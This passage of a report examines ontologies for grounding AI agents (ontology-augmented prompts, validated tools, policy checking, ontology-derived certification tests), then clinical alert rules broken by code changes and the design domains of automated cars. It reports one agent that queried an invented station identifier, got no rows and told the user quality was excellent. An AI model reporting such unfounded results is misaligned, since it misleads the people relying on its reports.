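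Claude Sonnet 4 also graded the answers on four measures. Terminology is the share of an answer's domain terms that match the ontology. Metric accuracy is the share of its figures that fall within the ontology's ranges, and regulatory compliance is the share of its cited regulations that the ontology lists. Role consistency is how well the answer fits the role's priorities and style.

Tuan and Sanyal report effect sizes as Kendall's W, which for n tasks and k conditions is

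W = χ² / (n(k − 1))

where χ² is a statistic that grows as more tasks rank the conditions in the same order. W is 0 if there is no consistent order and 1 if every task produces the same one. For Claude, it was 0.61 for role consistency, 0.46 for metric accuracy, 0.32 for regulatory compliance and 0.16 for terminology. In direct comparisons, the structured ontology beat no information on role consistency and metric accuracy for all three models. It did so on regulatory compliance only for Qwen, and on terminology for none.

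These effects are large by the usual conventions, but W covers all four conditions at once, so it can be high even if ordinary text works as well as the ontology. Claude's average scores suggest that ordinary text does work as well.

| Industry | No information | Ordinary text | Structured ontology | Ontology and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
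| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Banking, Vietnam | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Insurance, Vietnam | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

For Claude, text and ontology did not differ statistically significantly on any measure. Across all models, the ontology significantly outperformed text only on role consistency with Gemma. Tuan and Sanyal point out that their text was unusually well organised because it came from the same source as the ontology, and that a real company's documents would probably do worse. That is plausible, but it suggests that much of the benefit comes from writing the definitions down clearly.

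The paper's main interpretation is that an ontology helps most where the model has the least knowledge. The structured ontology raised Claude's scores by 0.29 and 0.28 in the Vietnamese industries, against an average of 0.12 in the other three. But in the same table, ordinary text raised the scores in financial technology and healthcare by 0.28 and 0.29, about as much as in the Vietnamese industries. Claude evidently lacked some knowledge of those two industries as well, so the ontology's smaller gains there may be due partly to its format.

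The ontology appeared to lower scores on some tasks. Claude's terminology score on a question about the combined ratio, an insurer's claims and expenses as a share of its premiums, fell from 0.81 to 0.50. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the added material displaced what the model already knew, but ordinary text on the same subject raised the score to 0.93, so extra material can't be harmful in general. The biggest drop, from 1.00 to 0.42, was on a question about PCI-DSS, the security standard for payment cards. That drop may be mostly noise, because the model scored 0.89 in the fourth condition, where it received the same ontology and the scoring did not alter its answer. Each of these figures is an average of only three answers.

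The larger problem is that the correct answers also came from the ontology. On a task about how long an insurer should take to assess an application, metric accuracy rose from 0.07 to 0.69. The model was unlikely to produce the ontology's benchmark without being given it, so the gain shows that it used the figure it received, and a wrong benchmark would have produced the same gain. The terminology measure also penalises a correct term if the ontology lacks it. No human experts checked the grading, and Tuan and Sanyal cite research in which language models' specialist judgements matched those of experts only 64–68% of the time.

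### Limiting what a tool accepts

A tool that checks its inputs will reject an invalid value even if the model ignores the definitions in its context. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case where this mattered, in a factory analytics system at Siemens. A user asked an agent about defects at the bonding station. The agent queried the database for "BOND-1", a station that doesn't exist, and received no rows. It took this to mean there were no defects and reported excellent quality. The bonding station's real identifier was S4, and it had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

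Chethan's remedy is a file that lists a plant's stations, products, failure codes, certifications and so on. He calls it an ontology, although it is a set of Python dictionaries rather than a formal OWL ontology. When the agent calls a tool, a program looks up the station in the file. If the station isn't there, the program rejects the call and returns the valid identifiers. Otherwise, it retrieves the failure codes and standards that apply to that station, runs the query, and labels the result with the ontology version it used.

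He compared this with tools that accept any text, using 72 questions about six simulated operations, from aerospace to warehousing. The model, Qwen3-32B, invented 31 identifiers (43%) with free text and none with the ontology. The paper is unclear about the other free-text calls. Its results table lists 27 valid queries that returned nothing, separate from the 31 invented identifiers, but in the text, the 27 empty results come from the invented identifiers. Both accounts give 14 correct results.

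The zero was guaranteed because the program blocks any identifier that isn't on the list. The 43% is also less surprising given that the station names don't indicate that bonding is S4, so the model had to guess. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of permitted values would probably eliminate most of the invented identifiers. The experiment therefore supports giving the model a list, but doesn't measure what the relations in the ontology add.

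A list of valid stations also can't stop the agent from choosing the wrong one. Qwen3-32B made no such mistake in the 72 constrained calls, but five of the six operations had only six stations and the largest had 14. A real factory can have thousands of pieces of equipment.

A shared list can also help several agents use the same name for the same thing. On a separate platform, Chethan noticed that agents could call one machining station "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". All three names are sensible, but only one matched the ontology, so agents could pass each other names that their tools didn't recognise. Nothing ensured that the agents used the same version of the ontology either, so one could work from an old list of stations while another used a new one. Chethan observed these problems while building the platform and didn't measure how often they led to errors.

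It can be worse for agents to use different versions of the file than different names, because the check may still pass. In Chethan's aerospace file, S4 is the bonding station, and in his pharmaceutical file it is the tablet press. Similarly, if a plant renumbered its stations and only one of two agents had the updated file, they could use "S4" for different machines, and each agent's tools would accept it. Chethan therefore requires all agents in a session to use one fixed version, which keeps them consistent with each other, though that version could be out of date.

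### Compiling an ontology into tools

Chethan's list was written for its tools, whereas *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026) starts from existing formal ontologies and has a language model turn them into tools. Its agents read papers about cage-like molecules called metal–organic polyhedra and record how chemists made them. The records go into a knowledge graph, a network of facts organised by an ontology.

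First, GPT-5 reads the ontology and writes a Python function for each kind of entry. The formal axioms become hard constraints, such as which classes a relation may connect, and comments in ordinary language become softer guidance. The agent can change the graph only through these functions. To record a temperature, for example, it calls create_temperature with a number and a unit. The function looks up the unit in the ontology, checks the number, and creates the entry only if both are acceptable. Otherwise it returns an explanation, and the agent can correct its input or go back to the paper for a missing detail.

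Zhou and colleagues compared the agent's results for 30 papers with 6,705 hand-annotated items. Overall, 84.4% of the items the agent recorded were correct (precision), and it found 80.8% of the annotated items (recall). When the researchers switched off the error messages, the agent recorded fewer complete steps of each synthesis, so the constraints both rejected bad entries and helped the agent finish good ones.

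About one in six recorded items did not match the annotations, even though the tools had checked the entries against the ontology. Some mismatches may only be differences in wording, because the scoring required nearly exact agreement. But a tool would also accept 80 °C where the paper has 180 °C, because both are valid temperatures.

A graph can also be incomplete even when every entry is correct. For the chemicals used in each reaction, precision was 1.000 but recall was 0.582, so the agent missed about two in five. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to inconsistent names in the papers. Someone who searched the graph for every synthesis that used a particular solvent could trust the results returned, but some syntheses could be missing. As in Amazon's tools, the translation step can also go wrong, because a constraint has no effect if GPT-5 leaves it out of the code.

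### Rules consulted before an action

Checking values one at a time isn't enough if the verdict depends on how the agent will use them. Pathirage, Seneviratne and McGuinness, in *ARGOS*, consider an agent that writes its own database queries, such as

`SELECT name, SUM(salary) FROM employees WHERE dept_id > 10`

The query returns names and total pay in departments numbered above 10. It uses the department number only to select records and doesn't include it in the output. A company may want to let an agent select records by a column without letting it display that column's contents.

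In ARGOS, an OWL ontology describes the database's tables and columns, the policies for each agent, and the parts of a query. Software converts each new query into this vocabulary, and a reasoner then applies rules to every reference to a column. Simplified, the main rule is

∀r [ ∃p ( prohibits(p) ∧ agent(p) = agent(r) ∧ column(p) = column(r) ∧ use(p) = use(r) ) → violated(r) ]

A query's reference to a column is a violation if any policy prohibits the agent from using the column in that way. The reasoner marks the specific reference, so the agent can learn which part of its query to change.

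The printed rule for displaying a column skips columns inside a function such as SUM, presumably so that agents can report totals. This leaves a gap in the salary example, because most databases would require the query to end with "GROUP BY name", which produces one total per name. Unless two employees share a name, each total is one person's salary. The rules contain no condition on how many people a total covers, and the ontology deliberately leaves out individual rows. The administrator could prohibit all processing of salaries, but that would also block harmless totals.

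Pathirage and colleagues tested their design with 25 questions they wrote themselves, such as whether the ontology could represent a table or identify a violation. It handled all of them. This shows that the ontology can express the policies they had in mind, but it doesn't test the ontology against queries from real agents or attackers.

Other rule bases also cover what an agent must do after an action. Rei, a policy language from the early 2000s, has permissions, prohibitions, obligations, and dispensations, which are exemptions from obligations. Researchers have since adapted it to LLM agents. The policies are written in OWL, and a logic engine outside the model checks both tool calls and messages between agents. For example, a hospital might let its agent send medical records to an outside specialist but require it to notify the privacy officer afterwards. A dispensation could waive that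 requirement in an emergency. If two policies conflict, another rule determines which one takes precedence.

The ontology saves the hospital from listing every type of document. If it contains the axiom that every blood test is a medical record, the policy on medical records applies to blood tests automatically. But if nobody has classified genetic ancestry reports, a reasoner with an open-world reading can't conclude that they are medical records, and the obligation never arises. Obligations are also harder to enforce than prohibitions. A monitor can block a forbidden call, but if the agent never sends the notice, there is no call to block. The monitor can only raise an alarm after the deadline passes or refuse the agent's later requests.

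### Tests generated from an ontology

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose also using an ontology to generate tests for an agent before it goes into service. For each regulation, a program produces at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should detect a violation. If the regulation contains a threshold, the program adds cases just above and below it. The agent's pass rate then determines whether it receives a certificate. At least 95% means approval, 80% to 95% means that a person must review the agent, and anything lower means rejection.

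The June 2026 paper gives the ontology a "triple role" of informing the agent, supplying the tests and providing the standard for grading the answers. The pilot study was less circular because it measured four ways of writing tests against a separate checklist of 125 requirements from laws and regulations, 25 for each of five combinations of industry and country. A language model wrote the tests from a plain prompt naming the role and industry, from a grid of customer personas and test categories, from text drawn from the ontology, or from the structured ontology with 30% of its regulatory constraints removed. Each method produced 15 sets of 30 tests.

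| Source of the tests | Requirements covered (%) | Planted faults detected when run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 41 | 48 |
| Personas | 33 | 53 |
| Text from the ontology | 45 | 57 |
| Structured ontology | 48 | 40 |

Here, a requirement counts as covered if Claude Sonnet 4 judges that at least one test addresses it. The ontology had the highest coverage, but only its advantage over personas was statistically significant. Making three comparisons raises the probability of finding a difference by chance, so Tuan and Sanyal used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by three, up to a maximum of 1. The corrected p-values were 0.0006 against personas, 0.24 against the plain prompt and 1.0 against text. The advantage over personas also appeared when Qwen and Gemma wrote the tests.

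Tests from the ontology averaged 4.77 on a five-point scale for industry specificity, against 4.53 to 4.62 for the other methods. The difference was statistically significant, but Tuan and Sanyal had decided beforehand that only a difference of a full point would matter in practice. The ontology's tests also detected the fewest planted faults, although the differences between methods were not significant. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, but the paper reports these unfavourable results openly.

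The separate checklist is the most useful part of the study because it measures coverage against the law. Even the best method missed more than half of the legal requirements. Some of that shortfall is expected, since each set had only 30 tests and parts of the ontology had been removed. Still, the result is far below the 95% coverage that the certificate would require, and the certificate would measure coverage against the ontology rather than the law.

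### An agent with full marks

The June paper defines the coverage of a set of tests S as

coverage(S) = |{γ ∈ G : some test in S addresses γ}| / |G|

where G is the set of regulations in the ontology. A regulation that is missing from the ontology is therefore missing from both the top and the bottom of the fraction, and its absence can't lower the score.

Take the paper's example of a rule for banks:

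□ (amount > 10000 → ◇ file_ctr)

Here ◇ means "at this step or a later one", and file_ctr means filing a currency transaction report, which US banks must do for cash transactions above $10,000. Banks must also add together cash deposits that they know one person made on the same day. Suppose this formula is an ontology's only content on the subject. The ontology then has a concept for the amount of a transaction but none for a daily total.

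| Cash deposited by one customer in a day | Report required by the ontology | Report required by law |
|---|---|---|
| $9,999 | no | no |
| $10,001 | yes | yes |
| $6,000 in the morning, $6,000 in the afternoon | no | yes |

The agent learns from the ontology that it must report transactions above $10,000. The test generator finds this one regulation and produces the first two rows, one just below the threshold and one just above. The grader applies the same rule. The agent answers both correctly and the tests cover the only regulation, so the certificate records 100% for both accuracy and coverage. Once in service, the agent fails to report the customer in the third row.

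A language model that writes tests may have learned about daily totals in training and include the third row anyway. But if the grader follows the ontology strictly, it will mark an agent wrong for filing the report and right for not filing it, so better knowledge of the law would lower the agent's score.

The experiment across five industries had the same weakness. In the pilot, the separate checklist could have exposed the missing rule only if its author knew about daily totals. The same person designed the ontology and the checklist, so Tuan and Sanyal call their safeguard against circularity a "pseudo-control". If that person had misread a statute, both could have contained the mistake.

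### What a shared vocabulary is good for

The ontology is still useful as a reference, because every test needs a standard and the alternative is often worse. Without an ontology, each agent works from whatever its model learned in training. A compliance officer can read the ontology's rule on cash reports, notice what is missing and add it, and the correction then reaches the agent, the tests and the grader together. Schools similarly use one syllabus to teach, set exams and mark them, and the exams still show which students have learned the syllabus.

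This is a good argument for writing the ontology down and having people review it, but a weaker one for calling it ground truth, as Pathirage and colleagues do with their model of a database and its policies. Tests based on the ontology can't show that it is out of date. Reviewers can also overlook a missing rule, as with Greenlight's drafts. Because every part of the system uses the same ontology, an error in it spreads as quickly as a correction.

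Avoiding this circularity requires information from outside the ontology. For a bank, someone who hasn't seen the ontology could write test cases from the statutes, regulators' past decisions and the bank's audit findings, and lawyers could decide the correct answers. Replacing the grader with a different language model would reduce any bias specific to Claude, but the evaluation would still be circular if the new model graded against the same rules. Tuan and Sanyal plan to have outside experts check their list of requirements, which would be an improvement.

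Developers can also remove a known rule from the ontology and see whether their tests still detect an agent that breaks it. The pilot did something similar when it withheld 30% of the regulatory constraints. But the paper doesn't report coverage separately for the withheld rules, so readers can't tell how well the method handles gaps in the ontology.

A second, independent list can give a rough idea of how many requirements both lists miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if two lists contain a and b requirements, with m in common, the estimated total is ab/m. Across the three repetitions of the Vietnamese banking tests, the tests based on text covered 15 requirements and those based on the structured ontology covered 14. The differences that Tuan and Sanyal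 list imply that both sets covered 11 of the same requirements. The estimate is 15 × 14 / 11, or about 19, but the checklist contained 25.

The estimate is too low because the two sets of tests were not independent. The same model wrote both from the same content, so they tended to miss the same things. An outside expert's list should do better, although two experts with similar training will also miss some of the same things. Even without the estimate, the comparison is worthwhile because the two sets together covered 18 of the 25 requirements, more than either did alone.

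### Consistency with an ontology and truth about the world

In their earlier paper, Tuan and Sanyal propose a program that would check an agent's answers with an OWL reasoner. It would accept an answer a under the condition

valid(a, O) ⟺ O ⊭ ¬a

which means that the ontology O doesn't imply that a is false. Apply this to the customer with two deposits of $6,000. The ontology requires a report above $10,000 and contains nothing about daily totals. It doesn't imply that the bank must report this customer, so the answer "no report is needed" is valid. It doesn't imply that the bank need not report her either, so "a report is needed" is valid too. The two answers contradict each other, and the check accepts both.

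A stricter check could accept only answers that the ontology implies. It would reject both answers, which is safer, and someone would then have to look up the law. But it would still accept false answers that follow from false entries, such as a threshold entered as 100,000 instead of 10,000.

The Siemens experiment couldn't reveal errors of this kind, because the ontology and the simulated factories came from the same files, so the ontology listed exactly the stations that existed. Chethan says that an old factory, by contrast, may have inherited names, undocumented settings and control variables that no longer correspond to anything, so engineers first have to find out what is there. They may also have to settle disagreements, such as when two departments define "cycle time" differently.

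Suppose the engineers finish this work, and a technician later moves a temperature sensor from the bonding station to the next station without updating the records. The sensor's identifier is still valid, its readings are still plausible, and every agent still treats it as part of S4. The ontology remains consistent, but the agents now report the wrong station's temperature, and someone has to inspect the machine to discover the error.

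## Clinical alert rules and the medical codes they depend on

Hospitals have had problems like the moved sensor for decades. Their record systems contain hundreds of formal rules that remind doctors to order a test or warn them about a drug. The rules identify drugs, tests and diagnoses by codes that other departments or outside organisations maintain. Ontology drift occurs when the codes or medical practice change but the rules stay the same. A few hospitals have kept good enough logs to show how this happens.

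### How an alert finds its patients

A clinical alert rule is a condition that software evaluates when someone opens or changes a patient's record. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had one for patients on amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that often causes an underactive thyroid. To prompt yearly testing, the rule suggested a blood test for thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had a TSH test in the past year.

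The software doesn't search for the word "amiodarone". Each drug has a number in the record system, and the number for amiodarone was 40. Let takes40(p) mean that patient p has had drug 40 on record for at least a year, and tested(p) that p has a TSH result from the past year. The rule is then

∀p [ takes40(p) ∧ ¬tested(p) → alert(p) ]

The rule's grounding depends on the number 40, and nothing in the formula shows what 40 stands for.

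### The alert that faded

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstructed what happened to this rule. In November 2009, the record system's code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients who were already taking the drug kept code 40, so their alerts continued. New patients received code 7099, which the rule didn't recognise. Because the alert only applies after a year of treatment, the change had no visible effect until late 2010. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with code 40 came off the drug and new patients started it.

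The failure lasted until February 2013, when Adam Wright demonstrated the record system for a comparison of vendors' products. He chose the amiodarone alert as an example, but it did not appear for several test patients who had taken the drug for over a year without a thyroid test. The hospital corrected the rule the next day to accept either code.

Wright and his colleagues estimated the number of missed alerts by fitting a linear trend, adjusted for weekends, to the periods when the alert had worked and extending it over the period of the failure. The trend predicted 33,293 alerts, but the system produced 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. If none of the shortfall fell in the first year, the alert was missing roughly 40% of the time during the rest of the period. Fewer than 9,774 patients were affected, because one patient can trigger the same alert several times. Wright and his colleagues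 don't report whether any patients were harmed.

### Silence and false alarms

The same rule would have failed much more noticeably if the code for the test had changed instead. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues describe a laboratory that changed its code from "TSH" to "TSH3" when it introduced a newer version of the test. An alert recommending TSH testing then appeared for patients who had just been tested. The table combines the two code changes at an imaginary hospital where every patient has taken amiodarone for two years.

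| Drug code on record | Thyroid test in the past year | Correct response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | none | alert | alert |
| 7099 | none | alert | no alert |
| 40 | yes, filed as TSH3 | no alert | alert |
| 7099 | yes, filed as TSH3 | no alert | no alert |

The software makes a closed-world assumption, so it treats a code it doesn't recognise as absent. The alert fires when the drug is present and the test is absent, so an unrecognised drug code suppresses the alert and an unrecognised test code triggers it. In the last row, the two errors cancel out and the patient gets the correct response.

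Another alert at the Boston hospital suggested drugs that prevent clots, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who weren't already taking one. It relied on an outside service to classify drugs. After someone restarted the service's server, the service stopped placing any drug in the relevant classes, so the alert appeared for every coronary patient. In 19 days, the system produced 94,343 of these alerts instead of the expected 24,751. Wright and colleagues report that users complained almost immediately. They also complained quickly when a software upgrade set off inappropriate reminders throughout the system, including suggestions of a mammogram and a Pap smear for a healthy two-month-old boy.

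Missing alerts attract less attention. At another hospital, a fault cut off the results from an outside service that assessed orders for scans. For four days, an alert that normally appeared more than 1,000 times a day did not appear. Nobody complained, and the hospital found out only through automated monitoring.

A missing alert can also look like good care. If each overdue patient produces one alert, the number of alerts is

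A = N × u

where N is the number of patients the rule recognises and u is the share of them who are overdue for the test. A is zero if every patient has had the test, but also if the rule recognises no patients. Similarly, a fall from 100 alerts to 50 could mean that doctors are ordering more tests or that the rule has lost half its patients. A report on the share of patients tested wouldn't settle the matter if it used the same code, because patients with code 7099 would be missing from both the numerator and the denominator.

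### How common the failures are

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software at American hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one alert malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. Changes to codes or data fields had contributed to malfunctions at 18 sites, and software upgrades had also contributed at 18. Users had reported malfunctions at 24 sites. No respondent was totally confident that their hospital could catch every malfunction before it reached users. The survey went to a professional mailing list, so people with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer, but respondents could only count the malfunctions they knew about.

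The later study collected 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites, mainly through interviews. In ten of them, someone had introduced a new code or term without updating a rule that needed it. In six others, the permitted values or their meaning had changed. For example, one record system switched from storing weights in pounds to storing them in kilograms, so a patient's weight of 154 became 70. A rule with a limit in pounds could then treat an average adult as a child. These two causes account for almost a quarter of the malfunctions. Mistakes in designing or building the rule account for 25, more than a third.

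False alerts outnumbered missing ones by 33 to 18, but this probably reflects how malfunctions are detected more than how often each kind occurs. Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and Wright and colleagues note that users are much more likely to report a false alert than a missing one.

A search of alert logs avoids some of this bias. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined five years of data on 226 rules at a hospital in Oregon. An expert reviewed a graph of each rule's activity and picked out 21 that looked odd. The researchers confirmed four as malfunctions, found legitimate explanations for eight and couldn't classify nine. Neither users nor analysts had noticed any of the four. One was a flu vaccination alert that staff had forgotten to switch back on for two winters. Another alert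 disappeared after the hospital discontinued the department named in its rule. That department had existed in the software mainly for scheduling and billing.

By one estimate, a hospital with more than 200 alerts will find one or two malfunctions a year. That is probably too low, since some of the nine unclassified cases may have been malfunctions and a rule that had never worked might not have looked odd on a graph.

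### Vocabularies that change every month

The amiodarone code belonged to one hospital's system. Many hospitals also use SNOMED CT, an international medical vocabulary with more than 350,000 concepts. Each concept has a permanent number, one or more names, and relations to other concepts, such as "viral pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia". SNOMED International, which maintains the vocabulary, publishes a new edition every month. The *SNOMED CT June 2026 International Edition* (2026) came out on 1 June, and the *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026) on 1 July.

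New concepts are the simplest change. The National Library of Medicine's *Changes in the March 2026 US Edition* (2026) reports that the edition added 114 US-specific concepts to the international content. A rule with a fixed list of codes does not cover a new concept until someone adds its code to the list.

When SNOMED International retires a concept, its number stays in the files with an inactive status, so old records remain readable. Names attached to retired concepts used to carry a "Concept Non Current" indicator, but SNOMED International has stopped adding the indicator and deactivated the last 111, according to its *SNOMED CT February 2026 International Edition* (2026). A program that relied on the indicator to find retired concepts would now find none, and its users might conclude that all their codes were current.

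A concept can also keep its number and change its place in the hierarchy. SNOMED International plans to revise the concept for neuroendocrine neoplasms, a group of tumours of hormone-producing cells, in the last quarter of 2026. According to SNOMED International's *2026 Early Visibility Release Notifications*, the aim is to follow the World Health Organization's latest classification of such tumours. Suppose a rule covers every patient with a tumour of this kind:

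covered(p) ⟺ diagnosis(p) ∈ D_v(c)

Here c is the concept, and D_v(c) is the set of c and everything below it in version v of the vocabulary. If the revision moves a tumour type into or out of this set, the rule covers different patients, even though its text and the patients' codes stay the same.

The United States made a much larger change on 1 October 2015, when hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, both American versions of the International Classification of Diseases. The number of diagnosis codes rose from about 14,000 to nearly 70,000. Rules that listed only ICD-9 codes did not match diagnoses recorded after the switch. Earlier records kept their ICD-9 codes, so anyone searching for patients with a disease in records from both periods needed both sets of codes.

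Replacing each code with its closest equivalent didn't always preserve the definition of a patient group. ICD-9-CM classed a heart attack as acute for eight weeks, but ICD-10-CM does so for only four. A patient who saw a doctor six weeks after a heart attack would have had an acute code before the switch to ICD-10-CM but not after it. If heart attacks occur at a steady rate, the switch roughly halves the number of survivors counted as acute cases at any one time. A researcher who compared the two periods might think care had improved, and a reminder intended for the first eight weeks after a heart attack would stop after four.

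### What a logic checker can compare

Ontology drift can arise when the vocabulary isn't updated to reflect changes in the world, when rules aren't updated to reflect changes in the vocabulary, or when two systems use different versions. A logic checker may report no errors in any of these cases.

Take the change from 40 to 7099. Suppose Ann started amiodarone in 2010, has had no thyroid test and receives no alert. The facts are takes7099(Ann), ¬tested(Ann) and ¬alert(Ann). A solver can make these facts and the rule true together by making takes40(Ann) false, so it reports no contradiction. It finds one only if somebody adds

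∀p [ takes7099(p) → takes40(p) ]

which means that anyone who takes drug 7099 counts as taking drug 40. The rule then requires an alert for Ann. But anyone who knew to add this axiom could have corrected the rule.

A solver would have been more useful for a lead-screening alert at the same hospital. The alert was for two-year-olds, whom Massachusetts requires doctors to test for lead. Someone, apparently by accident, added conditions on the patient's sex and smoking status but left their values blank. The software treated blank conditions as false, so the alert stopped for 850 days, and Wright and colleagues estimate that 176,708 alerts failed to fire. A solver that modeled how the software treats blanks could have shown that no child could satisfy the rule, much as Cedar Analysis detects conditions that can never be true. The amiodarone rule would have passed this test, because patients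 with code 40 could still satisfy it.

When the world changes, the information an alert rule lacks may be outside the software. In April 2023, alerts at the Mayo Clinic about patients without the right isolation precautions for their infections rose sharply. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) links the rise to the end of universal masking for COVID-19 at around the same time. Specialists who examined the alert found no errors in its logic and no recent changes to it. The masking policy probably wasn't the only cause, since most of the dismissed alerts came from one site, where bedside nurses, many of them new, felt that checking isolation precautions wasn't their job. Still, a checker had nothing to compare the rule with, because the rule itself had not changed.

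Different versions cause trouble when systems exchange codes. The March 2026 edition for the United States uses the international content from January, while the Australian edition of 30 April uses the content from April. Each edition can be consistent on its own, but the same code may have different concepts below it in each. Versions can also differ within one hospital. Staff usually build and test a rule on separate copies of the record system before moving it to the copy doctors use, and they sometimes move the rule without the list of drug codes it needs. AI agents can have the same trouble. *Scaling Multi-agent Systems* (Fleming, De Saint Marc and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent that defines a "User" as a database entry and another that defines it as an active session.

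### Fixing the version, or following the changes

One remedy is version pinning, or running a rule against a fixed edition of the vocabulary until someone deliberately switches to a newer one. In its *SNOMED CT-AU 30 April 2026 release note* (2026), the Australian Digital Health Agency asks users to identify the edition with a version string when they use its codes, so a receiving system can determine which definitions apply. Pinning would prevent the revision of neuroendocrine tumours from suddenly changing which patients a rule selects.

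New drugs can still come on the market after a hospital pins its list of drug codes. When Equetro, a new brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine, was introduced, one medical centre added it to the drug dictionary but not to a rule that recommends regular checks of the drug's level in the blood. Patients whose doctors switched them from an older brand to Equetro no longer triggered the alert. A pinned list would also have left out Equetro.

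Wright and colleagues recommend software that shows which rules a change in terminology will affect. Searching the rules for code 40 would probably have prevented the amiodarone failure with little effort. The same kind of search wouldn't have helped with Equetro, because no existing rule contains a newly created code.

A rule could instead refer to the active ingredient, so that it covers new brands automatically. This works if the classification is correct and available, which it wasn't for the anti-clotting drugs. The ingredient may also be too broad. One alert for fluticasone inhaled as an asthma treatment also appeared for patients who used the drug as a nasal spray. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that involved the way a patient takes a drug, including both false and missing alerts.

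### Tests on today's records

Regression tests check that old rules still work after a change. A test of the amiodarone rule might use a stored record of a patient who has taken the drug for two years without a thyroid test, and confirm that the alert appears. If the hospital created that record in 2008, it contains code 40, and the test will keep passing even after new prescriptions start getting a different code. The test has to enter the prescription through the same screen that doctors use, so that the record gets the current code, and then backdate it by a year.

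Real patient records help test an alert rule because they contain combinations that nobody thought to invent. The records have to be recent, and someone has to decide, without using the rule's own codes, which patients should have received an alert. For amiodarone, a pharmacist could search prescriptions for the drug's name.

Testing found only five of the 68 malfunctions in the later study by Wright and colleagues. This count understates the value of testing, because the study left out most faults that hospitals found and corrected before a rule went into use. But some hospitals forbid tests on the live system, so they can't easily check that a rule still works where doctors use it.

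### Watching how often alerts appear

Monitoring can catch failures that nobody thought to test for. Kassakian and colleagues tried control charts, a manufacturing method that raises an alarm when, for example, a count is more than three standard deviations from its average or stays on one side of the average for eight periods in a row. The charts suited 154 of the 226 rules. They flagged 62 of these, including 18 of the 19 that the expert had found odd, for a sensitivity of 95% and a precision of 29%.

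Both figures compare the charts with the expert's judgment, not with confirmed malfunctions. The charts did flag three of the four confirmed malfunctions. They presumably couldn't handle the flu alert because staff switch it off every year, so it has no steady rate. Someone would also have had to investigate 62 rules, though that is about one a month over five years.

More elaborate statistics may help find malfunctions. Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) tested six models in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, and a later paper, *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, reports that all six found the known malfunctions. The number of false alarms also matters to a hospital. Methods that look for changes in how often an alert fires will not easily find a rule that has never worked, and 37 of the 68 malfunctions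 in the collection had been present since the rule went into use.

Hospitals can also monitor the data that a rule depends on. An analyst at the medical centre found the Equetro problem after noticing a sudden fall in prescriptions for the older brand. For amiodarone, the hospital could have compared the number of new prescriptions containing the drug's name with the number containing code 40. The counts would have diverged within weeks of the change in November 2009, about a year before the first missed alert.

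### Updates proposed by language models

A language model could do some of this work. It may know that Equetro is carbamazepine, or learn this from the pharmacy's notice, and propose adding the new code to the rule. A pharmacist could check such a proposal in a minute. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, lists building ontologies autonomously with language models as one of the field's open challenges.

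The chemistry agents in the previous section give some idea of how accurately a model might propose updates to alert rules, although they recorded facts under a fixed ontology rather than revising one. Most of what they recorded was correct, but they missed about a fifth of what they should have found. If a model did equally well on alert rules, a reviewer could reject most of its wrong proposals but would not see the updates it missed. The hospital would still have to find those by comparing its rules with its prescriptions.

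## Automated driving and the situations its specifications left out

An automated car has a few seconds to respond to whatever is in front of it, including things that nobody thought to describe. Developers therefore limit the conditions in which the car may drive, and some have proved that a car will avoid certain crashes if stated assumptions hold. American investigators have published detailed records of cars that failed in ordinary conditions, so readers can work out what the software lacked.

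### Where and when a car may drive itself

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of conditions its developers designed it for. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, defines the term broadly in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to the robotaxi company Waymo. Its definition covers limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

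ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, provides a common vocabulary for writing an operational design domain (ODD). Much like an ontology, it sorts conditions into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself. A developer can use it to declare that a car may drive on city streets at up to 45 mph but not in heavy rain, and a regulator can read the declaration without learning the company's private terms.

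Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. When Uber tested automated cars in Arizona in 2018, its operational design domain (ODD) allowed mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph and most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software would start only on a mapped route, but the person in the driver's seat had to judge the weather.

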